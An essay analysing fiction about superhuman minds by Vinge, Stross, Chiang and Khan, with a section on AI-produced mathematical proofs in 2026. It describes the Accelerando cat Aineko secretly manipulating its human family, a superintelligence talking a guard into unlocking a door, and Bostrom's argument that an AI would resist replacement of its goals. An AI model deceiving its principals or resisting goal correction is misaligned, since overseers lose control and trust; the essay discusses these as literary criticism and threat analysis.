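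The programmer Hal Finney made a better objection in the same discussion. He argued that insects understand people rather well for their own purposes, even though they are the usual comparison for how little people will understand superhuman minds. A butterfly has no theory of human society, but it avoids large animals, including humans, and so deals with the part of human behaviour that affects it. Lice and cockroaches have long thrived among people. Similarly, people might be able to predict the few things about a superhuman mind that affect them, while missing everything that it would consider interesting.

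Finney's insects, however, got their good habits through natural selection rather than reasoning. Earlier insects with worse habits died, and even the good habits fail when people do something new. A butterfly may flee from a hand but not from a windscreen or an insecticide. Humanity would have to get its predictions right in far fewer attempts.

People can still foresee some things about a superintelligence. If it wanted something that they were determined to prevent, they could expect to lose without knowing how. They could also expect it to need matter and energy, since nearly any large project does, and to travel no faster than light, unless physicists are badly mistaken. Vinge's wall hides its inventions, its methods and what it would be like to be such a mind. If people don't know its aims, the wall also hides the outcome, because chess shows only that they can foresee success at a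 known goal. A safety engineer could do a good deal with the predictable part, but a novelist also needs the parts that can't be predicted.

Another participant, Mike Lorrey, suggested that the singularity is really a horizon, which recedes as people become more intelligent and see further, so nobody ever reaches it. Vinge agreed that it might look this way to somebody who was becoming more than human. He still preferred "singularity" because the change might be more like a four-cell embryo becoming a child, and it seems odd to say that the embryo has merely moved along. Lorrey's idea reassures only those who change, because the horizon does not recede for people who stay as they are.

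### Campbell's letter

Vinge had hit this wall himself long before he wrote about it. According to *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), he wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, in his last year of high school. According to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*, its hero is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee whom surgeons have given human-level intelligence and a wireless link. John W. Campbell's magazine *Analog* published the story in 1966. Vinge later thought the important story would have been a sequel about the first human to receive the same treatment, but he never wrote it.

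Vinge once tried something similar, and Campbell's rejection letter, as Vinge remembered it, began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A web page called *YouCannotWriteThatStory* gives a slightly different wording and suggests that Campbell may have meant only that Vinge could not sell it to him. Perhaps he did, but Campbell had faced the problem himself thirty years earlier in his story "The Machine", where he sent the superior intelligence off the planet.

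Norman was a clever choice of hero because he is a chimpanzee. When his intelligence is raised to human level, a human author can describe it from experience. The author could not do this for a human hero whose intelligence was raised by the same amount.

Campbell still exaggerated. Daniel Keyes had published "Flowers for Algernon" in 1959, in which an operation turns Charlie, a man with a low IQ, into a genius who keeps a diary. But Charlie's genius stays within the human range, and Keyes shows it mostly through his spelling, vocabulary and growing impatience with other people. Arthur Conan Doyle was presumably slower than Sherlock Holmes, but he could take a week over a deduction that Holmes makes at a glance, and he knew the solution before he invented the clues. Because authors have more time than their characters, they can imitate weak superhumanity quite well. Extra time does not help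 them imitate strong superhumanity, just as it does not help the dog think like a human.

Vinge told an audience in 2005 that many hard science fiction writers felt they had to deal with the singularity, if only to explain how they could keep it partly offstage. He compared his own speculation about life after the singularity to a tadpole's views on managing wetlands.

### Coming home to an empty Earth

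*Marooned in Realtime* never shows the singularity. For an earlier novel, *The Peace War* (1984), Vinge had invented the bobble, an unbreakable mirrored sphere inside which time stops. A person in a bobble comes out after a set period, which may be a week or a million years, and feels that no time has passed.

People enter bobbles for many reasons. Wil Brierson, a detective, is put in one by a thief he was about to catch, and loses his wife and children for good. About two centuries from now, while he and the others are inside, everybody else disappears, and those who come out later find the Earth empty. By the time of the main story, some fifty million years on, about three hundred of them are left, and two women are trying to gather them all in one place and time so that the human race can start again.

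Vinge does show the years leading up to the disappearance. The travellers left home at different dates, and those who left a few decades later have far more powerful equipment than the rest. They have automated factories and weapons, and links between mind and machine that the earlier travellers find hard to imagine. The gap widens with each decade closer to the disappearance. A reader can extrapolate the trend to that point, much as Vinge's science-fiction writers did with theirs.

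Nobody knows what happened at that point, but the survivors have theories. One blames alien invaders, another thinks people destroyed themselves, and a religious man thinks Christ returned. The traveller who left last, and so knew the most advanced society, suspects that humanity went on to something greater and that the people in the bobbles missed it. Vinge's later essay suggests he preferred this last answer, but the novel never confirms it.

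Instead he gives the reader an ordinary murder mystery. Somebody tampers with the controls before a long jump, and one of the two women is left outside while everyone else is in stasis. She lives alone for decades on a wild Earth, keeps a diary, and dies before anyone comes out. Brierson solves her murder. Readers expect a detective story to show that a clever enough person can explain what happened, and Vinge meets that expectation for her death but not for the disappearance of several billion people.

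Vinge keeps the superhuman minds out of the story, which suits the argument about knowledge well. He never has to invent a superhuman thought, and his characters are as ignorant as he is. The bystanders' position is also rather bleak. Brierson would see the same empty planet whether humanity's successors had triumphed or humanity had been murdered, and if the people left behind cannot tell which happened, they cannot know whether to mourn.

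But a writer can use absence only once or twice. An empty Earth has no superintelligence for anyone to live beside, so the survivors become the most important people in the world again. In this respect, the novel is hardly a bystander story after its first disaster.

Vinge later found a way to write about humans who share a galaxy with superhuman minds. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature differ across the galaxy, so superhuman minds can exist far from its centre but not in the regions where most of the human characters' story takes place. The characters in *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) live in a region where such minds cannot exist, and they do not know that other regions are different. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* notes the irony that readers know what these people will never discover, and that at the end they choose the wrong direction for their next voyage. Their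 plan is sensible given what they know, but readers can see that it cannot work.

### The refugees of *Accelerando*

By 2005 some writers had begun to set stories in the near future, when the singularity was supposed to happen. They were attempting what Vinge called the nearly impossible task of writing a fun story about characters "slipping beyond human ken". He named Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), then forthcoming, as one of the most interesting attempts. Stross, a British writer and former programmer, first published it as nine linked stories that follow three generations of one family through the twenty-first century and beyond.

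Manfred Macx, in the first generation, has good ideas and gives them away. The people he makes rich pay his hotel bills out of gratitude. He relies so heavily on his glasses to remember and search for things that when a thief takes them, he hardly knows who he is. At this stage a quick and well-equipped human can still make a difference, and in the opening story Manfred helps uploaded lobsters, digital copies of real ones, escape human control.

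His daughter Amber escapes her mother through a legal trick that makes her a company's property, and goes to work near Jupiter. A copy of her mind later travels to another star on a ship about the size of a soft-drink can. The travellers find that the great minds that once lived along their route are gone, leaving behind commercial schemes and companies that have outlived the people they were meant to enrich. While they are away, much the same happens in their own solar system. Amber's son Sirhan, a historian born to the version of her who stayed at home, grows up among the people who have had to leave.

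A new economy called Economics 2.0 drives them out. It replaces money with a more elaborate and far more efficient system based on detailed models of what each participant wants. Humans can trade in it only after altering their minds so drastically that hardly anything human is left. Nobody forbids unaltered humans to take part, but their money is obsolete and they are too slow to compete. In 2025, some researchers treated this kind of exclusion as a serious forecast.

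The new economy's most successful members, whom the humans call the Vile Offspring, descend partly from human minds and partly from companies and software. They take the inner planets apart, beginning with Mercury, and turn the material into computers orbiting the sun, because computing is worth more to them than ground for people to live on. The remaining humans retreat to cities floating in Saturn's atmosphere. The Offspring keep sending them reconstructions of dead people, built from historical records, and the refugees find these people somewhere to live without knowing why they were sent.

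Stross never writes from the point of view of one of the Offspring. He reports what they do to their surroundings, and between scenes he gives short bulletins on the state of the solar system. An early one compares how much thinking a day's newborn babies and a day's new microprocessors will add. The reader can follow the figures without learning what the thinking is about.

Stross's humans understand their successors in the way refugees understand a war. A family that flees a war may know very little about either side's aims, but it knows which roads are closed and what its savings will still buy. The chess argument does not rule out this kind of knowledge. The humans can tell that the Offspring's next idea will require more planets, even though they cannot foresee the idea itself.

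The name "Vile Offspring" also reflects the refugee's view. Moravec had hoped that people would take a parent's pride in their mind children. Here the parents have lost their home to their children and are bitter about it. Readers get no other account of the Offspring, so they should probably allow for some unfairness, although the missing planets are strong evidence against the Offspring.

The refugees live fairly well. They can copy themselves, change bodies and come back from the dead, powers that would have seemed godlike in 2005. By the end they have settled far from the sun, where they bring up children and quarrel about their marriages. But they have lost the Earth, their place in the economy and any say in what happens to the rest of the solar system.

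### The cat

Aineko begins the book as a robot toy cat that Manfred owns and keeps improving. At first it does little more than a clever pet would, but later it improves itself. It translates, gives advice, goes along to the stars and makes sarcastic remarks, and the family treats it as a sort of talking heirloom.

Near the end, the Macxes learn that Aineko has long been far more intelligent than they are and has been steering the family for its own purposes. It returns to ask for a copy of Manfred's mind, because it has a use for one. Stross later explained that the cat body was a puppet the machine kept because people are easier to manage when they think they are dealing with a toy. Some readers suspect that Aineko is also the narrator.

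Butler had warned that people would become to the machines what the dog is to man. The Macxes think they own the animal they feed, repair and confide in, but it has been keeping them as pets. People judge who is in charge partly by who is larger, who gives the orders and who is treated as a pet, and these signs would tell them little about a machine that did not care about looking dignified.

The trick also lets Stross get around Campbell's objection. He has no more idea than anyone else how a superhuman mind would plan three generations of a family's life, and he never shows the planning. He shows a series of actions that seem unimportant, and then shows that the plan has succeeded. Readers who go back to the early chapters find the cat washing itself, or asking a question that seemed idle at the time. They can now suspect every such moment, but Stross doesn't tell them which ones mattered.

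## Ted Chiang, 2000: scientists who can only interpret others' discoveries

Vinge kept his superhuman minds out of sight because he thought no human author could work out what they would do. The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang also keeps his out of sight in "Catching Crumbs from the Table", a one-page story published in the science journal *Nature* on 1 June 2000. The story is written as an editorial from a future scientific journal, whose readers are scientists trying to work out what cleverer beings have already discovered.

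The cleverer beings are "metahumans", whose intelligence comes from a gene therapy that their parents chose for them before birth. They share results by digital neural transfer (DNT), which only their brains can receive. The editor recalls that as metahumans came to dominate research, they released more and more of their findings only through DNT, and journals had to print second-hand accounts in human language. Without DNT, people could not fully understand earlier results or make good use of new tools, which left them less prepared for later research. Soon even the most brilliant humans found the translations puzzling. Nobody has sent the journal a report of original research for twenty-five years.

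Like Bernal's brains in cylinders, metahumans are altered humans, but they don't keep ordinary people in a zoo and seem to want nothing from anyone. Ordinary people live in an "economy of abundance" and still have their families, culture and journals. They have lost understanding, and the scientists among them have also lost the work they trained for. The editor doesn't mention who governs, so readers can't tell how much power people still have.

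### Texts, appliances and neutrinos

Some scientists left the field. The rest turned to hermeneutics, the interpretation of texts, especially scripture. In the story, it means interpreting discoveries that no human could have made. They began with metahuman publications, because they had terabytes of translations that were cryptic but "presumably not entirely inaccurate". The editor reports some progress. Experiments have confirmed an interpretation, by someone called Humphries, of ten-year-old papers on histocompatibility genetics, which concerns whether a body accepts a transplant.

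Other scientists take apart metahuman devices to learn the physical principles behind them, not to sell rival products. They usually study the crystal structure of "nanoware" appliances, which has taught them something about mechanosynthesis, the building of materials molecule by molecule. The newest group observes metahuman laboratories from a distance. Its current interest is the ExaCollider, a machine under the Gobi Desert that gives off a puzzling pattern of neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything.

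With each method, the scientists have less to go on. Metahumans wrote the papers for other readers and designed the appliances to be used rather than understood, while the neutrinos merely leak from the collider. The scientists also detect the neutrinos with a portable instrument that metahumans made and no human understands, so when they see something odd, they can't be sure whether it comes from the collider or the detector. In an interview with Erickson (2025), *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, Chiang approved of a physicist's suggestion that machine learning could serve scientists as the electron microscope does, by showing them what they cannot otherwise see. Unlike the scientists in the story, people who use an electron microscope know roughly how it works and can usually tell a virus from a fault in the instrument.

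Some human science already resembles this. In *Science as Hermeneutics*, a physicist who calculates how particles scatter describes using an old, slow method, looking for patterns in the answers, and trying to turn those patterns into a shortcut. The old method already contains every pattern, but not in a usable form. One reader, an amateur who follows physics through other people's papers, replied that "the metahumans have arrived and you are one of them".

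Most people learn about science much as Chiang's scientists do, in translation and a little late. But a determined amateur can study physics, and can meanwhile trust that some other human understands it. In the story, studying is not enough to understand the science, and no other human understands it either.

### An editor with a journal to fill

The editor discusses all this as if reviewing a change in research funding, writing that "no doubt many of our subscribers remember" reading papers whose authors were the first people to obtain the results they described. According to SuperSummary, a study guide, Chiang wrote the story specifically for *Nature*. Its first readers therefore included many scientists who hoped to publish such papers in the same journal.

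The editor's journal depends on hermeneutics, so the editor is not the best judge of whether hermeneutics is worth doing. The editor also gives credit rather selectively, naming Humphries and Sugimoto, after whom the gene therapy is named, but no metahuman scientist, although metahumans have made all the original discoveries for a quarter of a century.

The story has had two titles. *Nature*'s editor apparently chose the original one, about crumbs, according to the blog post *"The Evolution of Human Science" or "Catching Crumbs from the Table"* (2017). It echoes a woman in Matthew's Gospel who says that even the dogs eat the crumbs from their masters' table. Intentionally or not, it likens humans to dogs, as Butler did. Chiang renamed the story "The Evolution of Human Science" for his 2002 collection, according to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*. The new title suggests that human science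 has merely changed, so the story's fictional editor would surely have preferred it.

### Bronze and steel

Some people in the story call hermeneutics a waste of time, comparing it to Native Americans researching bronze smelting when they could easily get steel tools from Europe. The editor replies that the comparison might be more apt if humans were competing with metahumans, but that there is no evidence of competition. The editor adds that humans, unlike most earlier cultures that met a more advanced technology, are not at risk of assimilation or extinction.

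This does not answer the critics, who said the research was useless, not that anyone was in danger. Abundance even helps their case, because people who get free steel have less need of bronze. The editor could have replied that the comparison is wrong because smelting bronze would be like doing original research at a level others passed long ago. Scientists who take apart metahuman appliances are more like Native Americans examining the steel to find out how Europeans made it, which would have been sensible.

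The comparison is also poor history. Andean smiths made bronze before Europeans arrived, and disease, war and the loss of land did Native Americans far more harm than the lack of a better metal. The editor makes assimilation and extinction sound like things that simply happen to people who fall behind. Chiang may well have wanted readers to notice that this leaves out the people who did the assimilating.

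Herche and Kern (2025) discuss this story briefly in *Scientists and Their Discoveries*, a postcolonial study of Chiang's fiction, before turning to two others. They find in it "a constant state of being overpowered" and a crisis of interpretation in which people have far more data than they can process. They connect it with the theorist Walter Mignolo's questions about who is producing knowledge, when and why.

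Mignolo's question suits the story because metahumans alone decide what to investigate at the frontier and in what form to publish it. But colonial powers mostly shut people out of knowledge they could have understood, by keeping them out of schools, laboratories and good jobs, so letting them in was a remedy. Access to the ExaCollider would not help Chiang's humans much, because they would be unable to follow the research even if metahumans treated them with perfect fairness. Power therefore explains only part of their position.

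### The parents' dilemma

The Sugimoto therapy works only on an embryo whose brain has not begun to form, so parents must decide for their child. If they then let the child use DNT, the child will join metahuman culture and "grow incomprehensible to them". If they forbid it in the early years, the editor says, the child will be as deprived as Kaspar Hauser, a youth who turned up in Nuremberg in 1828 and said he had grown up alone in a dark cell.

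A metahuman child without DNT would still have parents, friends and books, but the editor implies that life with only these would be something like solitary confinement for such a child. Hearing parents of a deaf child face a milder version of the problem, since a deaf child who grows up without sign language may end up with hardly any language. Those parents can learn to sign, though, while the parents in the story cannot learn DNT.

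Almost all parents now avoid the dilemma by refusing the therapy. Their choice is understandable, but they are turning down extraordinary abilities on the child's behalf, partly so that they can keep the child. Moravec hoped that people would accept being outgrown by their mind children, but most parents in Chiang's story choose not to be outgrown. The editor does not mention that, because of these refusals, few metahumans will have a personal reason to care about any ordinary human once the last human parents of metahumans have died.

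### How far the reassurance holds

The editor thinks human culture will survive because metahumans are not competing with humans and because nobody can turn an adult into a metahuman. The first reason is weak, because people who do not understand what metahumans are doing have little basis for saying that it will never interfere with human lives. Creve made much the same mistake when he took Golem's lack of hostility as proof of safety.

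The second is better, but the editor undermines it almost at once. The editor suggests that human researchers might discover a therapy that let individuals upgrade their minds gradually until they equalled metahumans, and that "that possibility alone justifies the continuation of human research". Yet the editor has just said that human culture is safe because no such therapy exists. If the research succeeded, the keenest scientists would probably be the first to take the treatment, and the journal would lose its best readers, who might be glad to go. Even so, the editor is promising that human science will last while recommending it partly as a way to leave it.

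The editor is more convincing when arguing that humans might find uses that metahumans overlook. The editor says metahumans' advantages tend to make them unaware of human concerns. For example, people who cannot catch a disease rarely look for a cure. Noticing a neglected problem may require a different situation in life rather than a better mind. Solving it is harder, especially when working from results that are ten years old and half understood. Asking a metahuman for help would be quicker, but the editor never suggests this.

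The editorial ends with a reminder that humans invented the technologies that made metahumans possible, "and they were no smarter than we". That is true, but those technologies were also Good's last invention, and the editorial's readers live after it. The inventors worked when humans could still reach the frontier of science, so their success shows that the readers are not stupid, but not that anything is left for them to discover.

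The editor's more modest claim, that hermeneutics adds to human knowledge just as original research did, is easier to defend. A fact that only metahumans know becomes part of human knowledge when someone works it out from a cryptic translation. The interpreter is no longer the first to discover it, and how much that matters depends on whether an activity keeps its value when others do it better, a question Bostrom took up in 2024.

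### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Chiang told Erickson that science fiction is not meant to predict anything, and that he likes it as a way to dramatise philosophical thought experiments. Still, by the autumn of 2026 many mathematicians were doing something close to textual hermeneutics.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Three days later, Tao and colleagues (2026) said in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the race to solve such problems was harming mathematics. All twenty-five signatories had won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in the subject.

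The medallists argue that the real goal of solving problems is understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until a student could learn it from a textbook. An AI can now supply the solution before any human has the idea, so the number of solved problems no longer measures human understanding. The medallists fear that without people willing to develop the AI's ideas, mathematics would lose the "human transmission chain" that passes ideas from one mathematician to another.

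Proofs and Prompts' *Two Responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains replies by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind and M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich. Nguyen points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. But whoever wrote each part understood it at the time, whereas an AI's proof may contain parts that no human has ever understood.

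Nguyen adds that nobody mourns the old methods of finding longitude now that satellites do it. However, most navigators were happy just to be told where they were, while many mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, not only that it is.

Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than output, but says that universities and journals have rewarded output for decades, so they have little reason to criticize machines for being good at it. He also asks why anyone should assume that an AI that can prove theorems will remain unable to explain them.

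### Deciphering the proofs

OpenAI released 372 more results on 6 October. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category* that one of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on since about 2009. The conjecture is that when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations in a system, even finding values that satisfy 1% is, in the worst case, as hard as some of the hardest puzzles computer scientists study.

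Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. She texted her husband that it felt like the work of someone on psychedelics, and that there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens". She then spent several weeks studying it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. By the end of the month she was lecturing on what she called her mental map of the proof. She had identified the main new idea and some smaller tricks that could be useful elsewhere.

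Humphries would recognise the work, but not the speed. Unlike Chiang's interpreters, Moshkovitz could also put questions to an AI. When she asked Astra what one part of the construction was supposed to achieve, it assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. Yuen had less success, and in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes spending a frustrating hour asking ChatGPT what an AI proof revealed about the wider subject and getting a mishmash of jargon from several fields. In *Even more on AI and math*, another researcher, whose own open problem an AI had settled, complains that the AI seems to have pressed on where most people would have looked for something simpler, but admits that it helped to know which way the answer went.

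People can also make the machines' proofs easier for others to follow. On 26 October OpenAI published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. Three scientists spent ten days making the proof more readable before its release, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę* ("Artificial Intelligence Has Refuted a Famous Hypothesis").

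Even a more readable proof may take years to digest. But *Math after AI* (2026) points out that universities now routinely teach undergraduates relativity and quantum mechanics, which took the most brilliant scientists generations to develop.

### Checking without understanding

OpenAI and Anthropic, which refuted the hypothesis independently, also published their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Chiang's scientists have no such check, so they can only presume that their translations are fairly accurate, and must run experiments to find out whether a decipherment is right. A mathematician with a Lean proof can be confident that a theorem is true without following the argument. But people still have to check that the statement in Lean means what the paper says it means, as the computer scientist Stefan Szeider pointed out in Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27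 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* ("AI Said to Have Refuted a 27-Year-Old Computer Science Hypothesis").

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is closer to Chiang's story. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November after working on it with the company's AI, Claude. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at a line a second without sleep. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł objected that the point of mathematics is to ask why, and that the proof does not answer that question at all.

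Here people have a translation that they know is accurate but still cannot understand. But one of the work's authors is human. The blog post *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz in the New York Times as saying that Alpöge seems to have played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. Strogatz compares the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. In Chiang's story, no human guides the metahumans' research.

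Two months earlier, Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, had posted a short story that could be a sequel to Chiang's. Its hero, according to Revue21's *Maths et IA* ("Maths and AI"), belongs in 2035 to a tiny "AI group" that deciphers the obscure texts an AI occasionally publishes. The group is all that remains of his department. He learns from an influencer that the Riemann hypothesis has been resolved. The influencer sent the final prompt and admits to understanding none of it. Schwartz's date was nine years too late, and comparing Alpöge to the influencer would be rather unfair.

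### Credit and access

Mathematicians also disagree about who should get the credit for an AI's proof. Tamindir reports that OpenAI signed its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis as a company, while Anthropic named Claude as the author of its own refutation. The Leiden Declaration, a joint statement on AI and mathematics, reserves authorship for humans. *Quick clarification on authorship* defends that position as a political choice rather than a consequence of what "author" means. It also reports that some mathematicians refused to sign the declaration because they thought an AI that produces a valid proof can deserve the credit.

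Chiang's editor implicitly sides with the humans by naming Humphries and no metahuman. Aaronson worries that real interpreters may get little credit for explaining proofs when a company releases hundreds of obscure ones at once. For two earlier results, Anthropic had instead paid two researchers to write up and announce a readable version. Aaronson notes that under that arrangement, a private company chooses who gets to speak for the AI.

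The mathematicians' exclusion is therefore partly commercial, and Mignolo's question fits them better than it fits Chiang's scientists. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Ramamohan Paturi, who co-proposed the exponential time hypothesis, says that publishing a proof does not give everyone equal access to the tools that produced it. More access would help mathematicians, because those with a powerful model can choose what to ask it. In October, an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had set up similarly insisted that the future of research "cannot consist only of understanding results produced by AI labs", and that mathematicians must be able to pursue their own questions, a freedom that Chiang's editor no longer asks for.

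Paturi's co-proposer, Russell Impagliazzo, was less hopeful. He told the same interviewer that AI would now do much or most of the solving and leave humans to verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further". If Doğan is right that AI may learn to explain its proofs as well as find them, mathematicians could lose the work of interpretation too. Chiang's scientists are still doing that work after twenty-five years, apparently because the metahumans never explained their discoveries.

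## Nora Khan, 2015: describing superintelligence without human features

In "Towards a Poetics of Artificial Superintelligence", Khan asked what language people should have ready for a superintelligence. None existed when she wrote, so she had nothing to interpret, unlike Chiang's scientists, who have plenty of metahuman papers they can't understand. Khan was then an editor in Boston who wrote about literature, games and cybernetics. The essay is a letter to a "Person of Interest, Advanced Bayesian, Future Guard" (a Bayesian revises beliefs by the rules of probability). It has no plot and no characters apart from the machine.

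Khan asks the recipient to picture the superintelligence in any form, perhaps as a ringing bell or a mile-long stripe of static. It might do nothing but count how often the word "God" appears in every text ever written. It might collect images of efficiency, such as armies marching and gears turning, and have them painted on every flat surface. People would be raw material to it. They would no longer have its attention or any hope of understanding it. Khan doesn't say whether they would still have jobs or governments.

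Khan argues that most fictional AIs think like people, so anyone who learns about AI from them will expect a superintelligence to have human motives. Its motives may be quite different. Nobody can directly describe a mind that nobody has met, but metaphor can give some sense of it. She therefore sees finding better metaphors as a modest way to prepare for an existential risk, one that could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

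### Aliens with two legs

The poet Jackie Wang visited the UFO museum in Roswell, New Mexico, and was disappointed by its aliens. In the passage that Khan quotes, Wang complains that aliens could look like anything, yet these had two legs, two eyes and a mouth, like humans with larger heads and one fewer finger on each hand.

Wang's own alien is impossibly large and also as small as a full stop. It communicates in smells, song and weeping, has the consciousness of a fungus, and dies every night and rises again in the morning. This is a great improvement on the museum's alien, but people also weep, and resurrection is an old idea. Wang seems to know this, since she says we strain to imagine foreignness and don't get very far.

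Her complaint applies better to machines than to aliens. Eyes have evolved many times on Earth, so aliens may well have them, and any creature that evolved would probably care about food, injury and offspring. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, points out that a machine need not care about any of these. He compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. They seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains have the same areas made of the same kinds of cells, so among all possible minds they are virtually clones. A machine's mind could be far more different from theirs. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on one island.

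Khan goes further, saying that words such as "friendly" and "moral" will not apply to a superintelligence. Bostrom's thesis that a superintelligence could have any goal doesn't support this, because the goal could be a kind one. He thought people could in principle build a machine that protected human values. Khan also says a superintelligence's motives would lie in frameworks that people can't access, but people can easily understand a wish to count the word "God", though they could not follow how the machine went about it.

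Khan is most annoyed when people picture a superintelligence as a very clever, nerdy human, which she calls boring and potentially disastrous. Bostrom traces this picture to computers, which were good at sums and oblivious to social context, and to the people who worked with them. The picture is dangerous because people who hold it would not expect a superintelligence to talk a guard into unlocking a door. Bostrom thought a self-improving machine might be nerdish at first and acquire tact and political skill later. Language models, however, could hold a pleasant conversation while they were still getting long multiplication wrong.

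Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, likewise reports that science fiction and pop culture encourage wrong assumptions about superintelligence. Bostrom, interviewed by Fitch in *Letter from Utopia*, blamed such assumptions on what he calls good-story bias. A film or novel usually needs humanlike characters who meet harder and harder problems, so audiences see many robots with grudges and few worlds that end suddenly for no dramatic reason. In his book he makes a similar point about old magazine covers, which showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, most likely because the publisher knew what customers wanted. Writers may realise that a superintelligence would be strange, and also that a strange one is hard to sell. Lem managed to portray a strange one partly by having Golem admit that its personality was put on.

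### Nine images

Khan offers a glossary of nine images, drawn largely from Bostrom's book, and hopes that none of them is anthropomorphic. Only the hurricane, the star system and the swarm don't involve people. The architect, the sovereign, the agent and the search party are people at work, and people make frontlines and scaffolding. Khan also calls her machine "She" "for convenience", although "it" would have been just as convenient. The capital letter suggests a goddess, which is also a kind of person.

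Bostrom had told the journalist Ross Andersen that it is best to think of an AI as a force of nature, strong but indifferent. Khan accordingly starts with a hurricane, which may hit or miss the city, and which people can track but can't argue with. The image conveys scale and indifference very effectively.

But Khan also calls a hurricane "nature endowed with a specific purpose", because it moves heat about until temperatures balance. That balance is an effect of the hurricane rather than its purpose. A hurricane weakens over cold water without looking for a way around it, and storms don't learn from the sea walls that towns build. A superintelligence with a goal would look for ways around obstacles and study people's defences, which is a large part of why people fear it. A hurricane is nearly the reverse of the chess master whose moves a beginner can't predict, because its path is roughly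 predictable a day ahead but it has no goal.

The star system has a similar fault. Khan describes two dwarf stars orbiting a pulsar, a dense, rapidly spinning star, and the image conveys remoteness and enormous energy. But astronomers can calculate the paths of such stars far in advance, and stars don't try to acquire anything. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to seek more resources whatever its final goal, but anyone who pictured it as a star might conclude that people would be safe if they kept their distance.

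"Sovereign" is Bostrom's term for an AI with an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-range objectives, as opposed to an oracle, which answers questions, or a genie, which carries out single commands. Khan imagines a sovereign that, during a drought, gives the stored water to plants and animals, which it needs for fuel, and lets people go thirsty. Khan is right that a ruler can kill people without malice. But she has just described this sovereign as a living set of scales that decides what is fairest, and a judge who weighs people's claims has to pay attention to them.

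Khan adds that even if we made the sovereign, its choices "have nothing to do with us". But someone has to grant the sovereign its mandate. If a water board gives a machine control of its reservoirs and the machine's choices leave the town to die of thirst, the board's decision played a large part in those deaths.

Khan's architect redesigns its own mind and builds virtual palaces to keep digital workers happy. This conveys that a superintelligence would remake its surroundings to suit itself. It also suggests that somebody understands what is being built, which isn't true of AI so far. According to The Spectator, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say in their recent book that today's AIs are "grown, not crafted" and that nobody understands their inner workings. A superintelligence might understand itself much better than its makers did, or it too might grow successors without understanding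 them.

Khan pictures programmers standing on scaffolding as they carefully set goals for a growing AI, until it climbs out of their reach. Bostrom had used the word for a safety technique in which engineers give a young AI simple, temporary goals and replace them with better ones once it can understand them. By his own argument, though, the AI has a reason to stop anyone from replacing its present goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it later.

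In computing, an agent is any system that chooses actions to reach a goal, and Khan's image of an agent rightly puts the goal first. An agent in the ordinary sense acts on behalf of somebody else, but Khan's acts for nobody else. It resembles the spy in a thriller, with one mission, no attachments and no feelings. She presents this as the absence of human qualities, but a man without attachments is a recognisable human type that is popular in films.

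Khan's image of a search party conveys how strangely a thorough search can end. In one experiment that Bostrom describes, an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its solution was a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The image fits less well in another respect, because people normally send out a search party to find someone who is lost. Khan's looks for a thousand tons of material for wind turbines, and she says that our main job would be to keep out of its way. That might be difficult for people driving vehicles that it was collecting as material.

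Khan's image of the swarm drops the assumption that each body has one mind. The thousands of AI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 could count as one mathematician or as thousands. Khan says that a swarm suits a superintelligence better than any human comparison, although her first example of a swarm intelligence is humankind. The frontline is the weakest of her nine images, because a front needs two sides that are aware of each other. Khan partly withdraws it by adding that there might be no war at all.

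The best defence of the glossary is that readers don't have to choose a single entry. The sovereign lacks indifference, which the hurricane supplies, but a hurricane has no goal, so readers also need the agent. Physics students likewise learn something true when they hear that light is in some ways like a wave and in others like a stream of particles, even though the two pictures don't fit together. But the students also get equations they can use to determine when each picture applies, while Khan's readers have to work that out for themselves.

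### Exponentials and asymptotes

A reader could finish the essay with strong feelings about superintelligence but no idea how anyone would build, test or stop one. Ornate language can take the place of technical understanding, and in one passage it gets in the way. Khan writes that we don't see ourselves leaning against "an asymptote that will shoot up skyward" because most of us do not think in exponential terms. Here she conflates exponential growth with hyperbolic growth, which is the kind that has a vertical asymptote. How long people have to prepare depends heavily on which curve AI follows.

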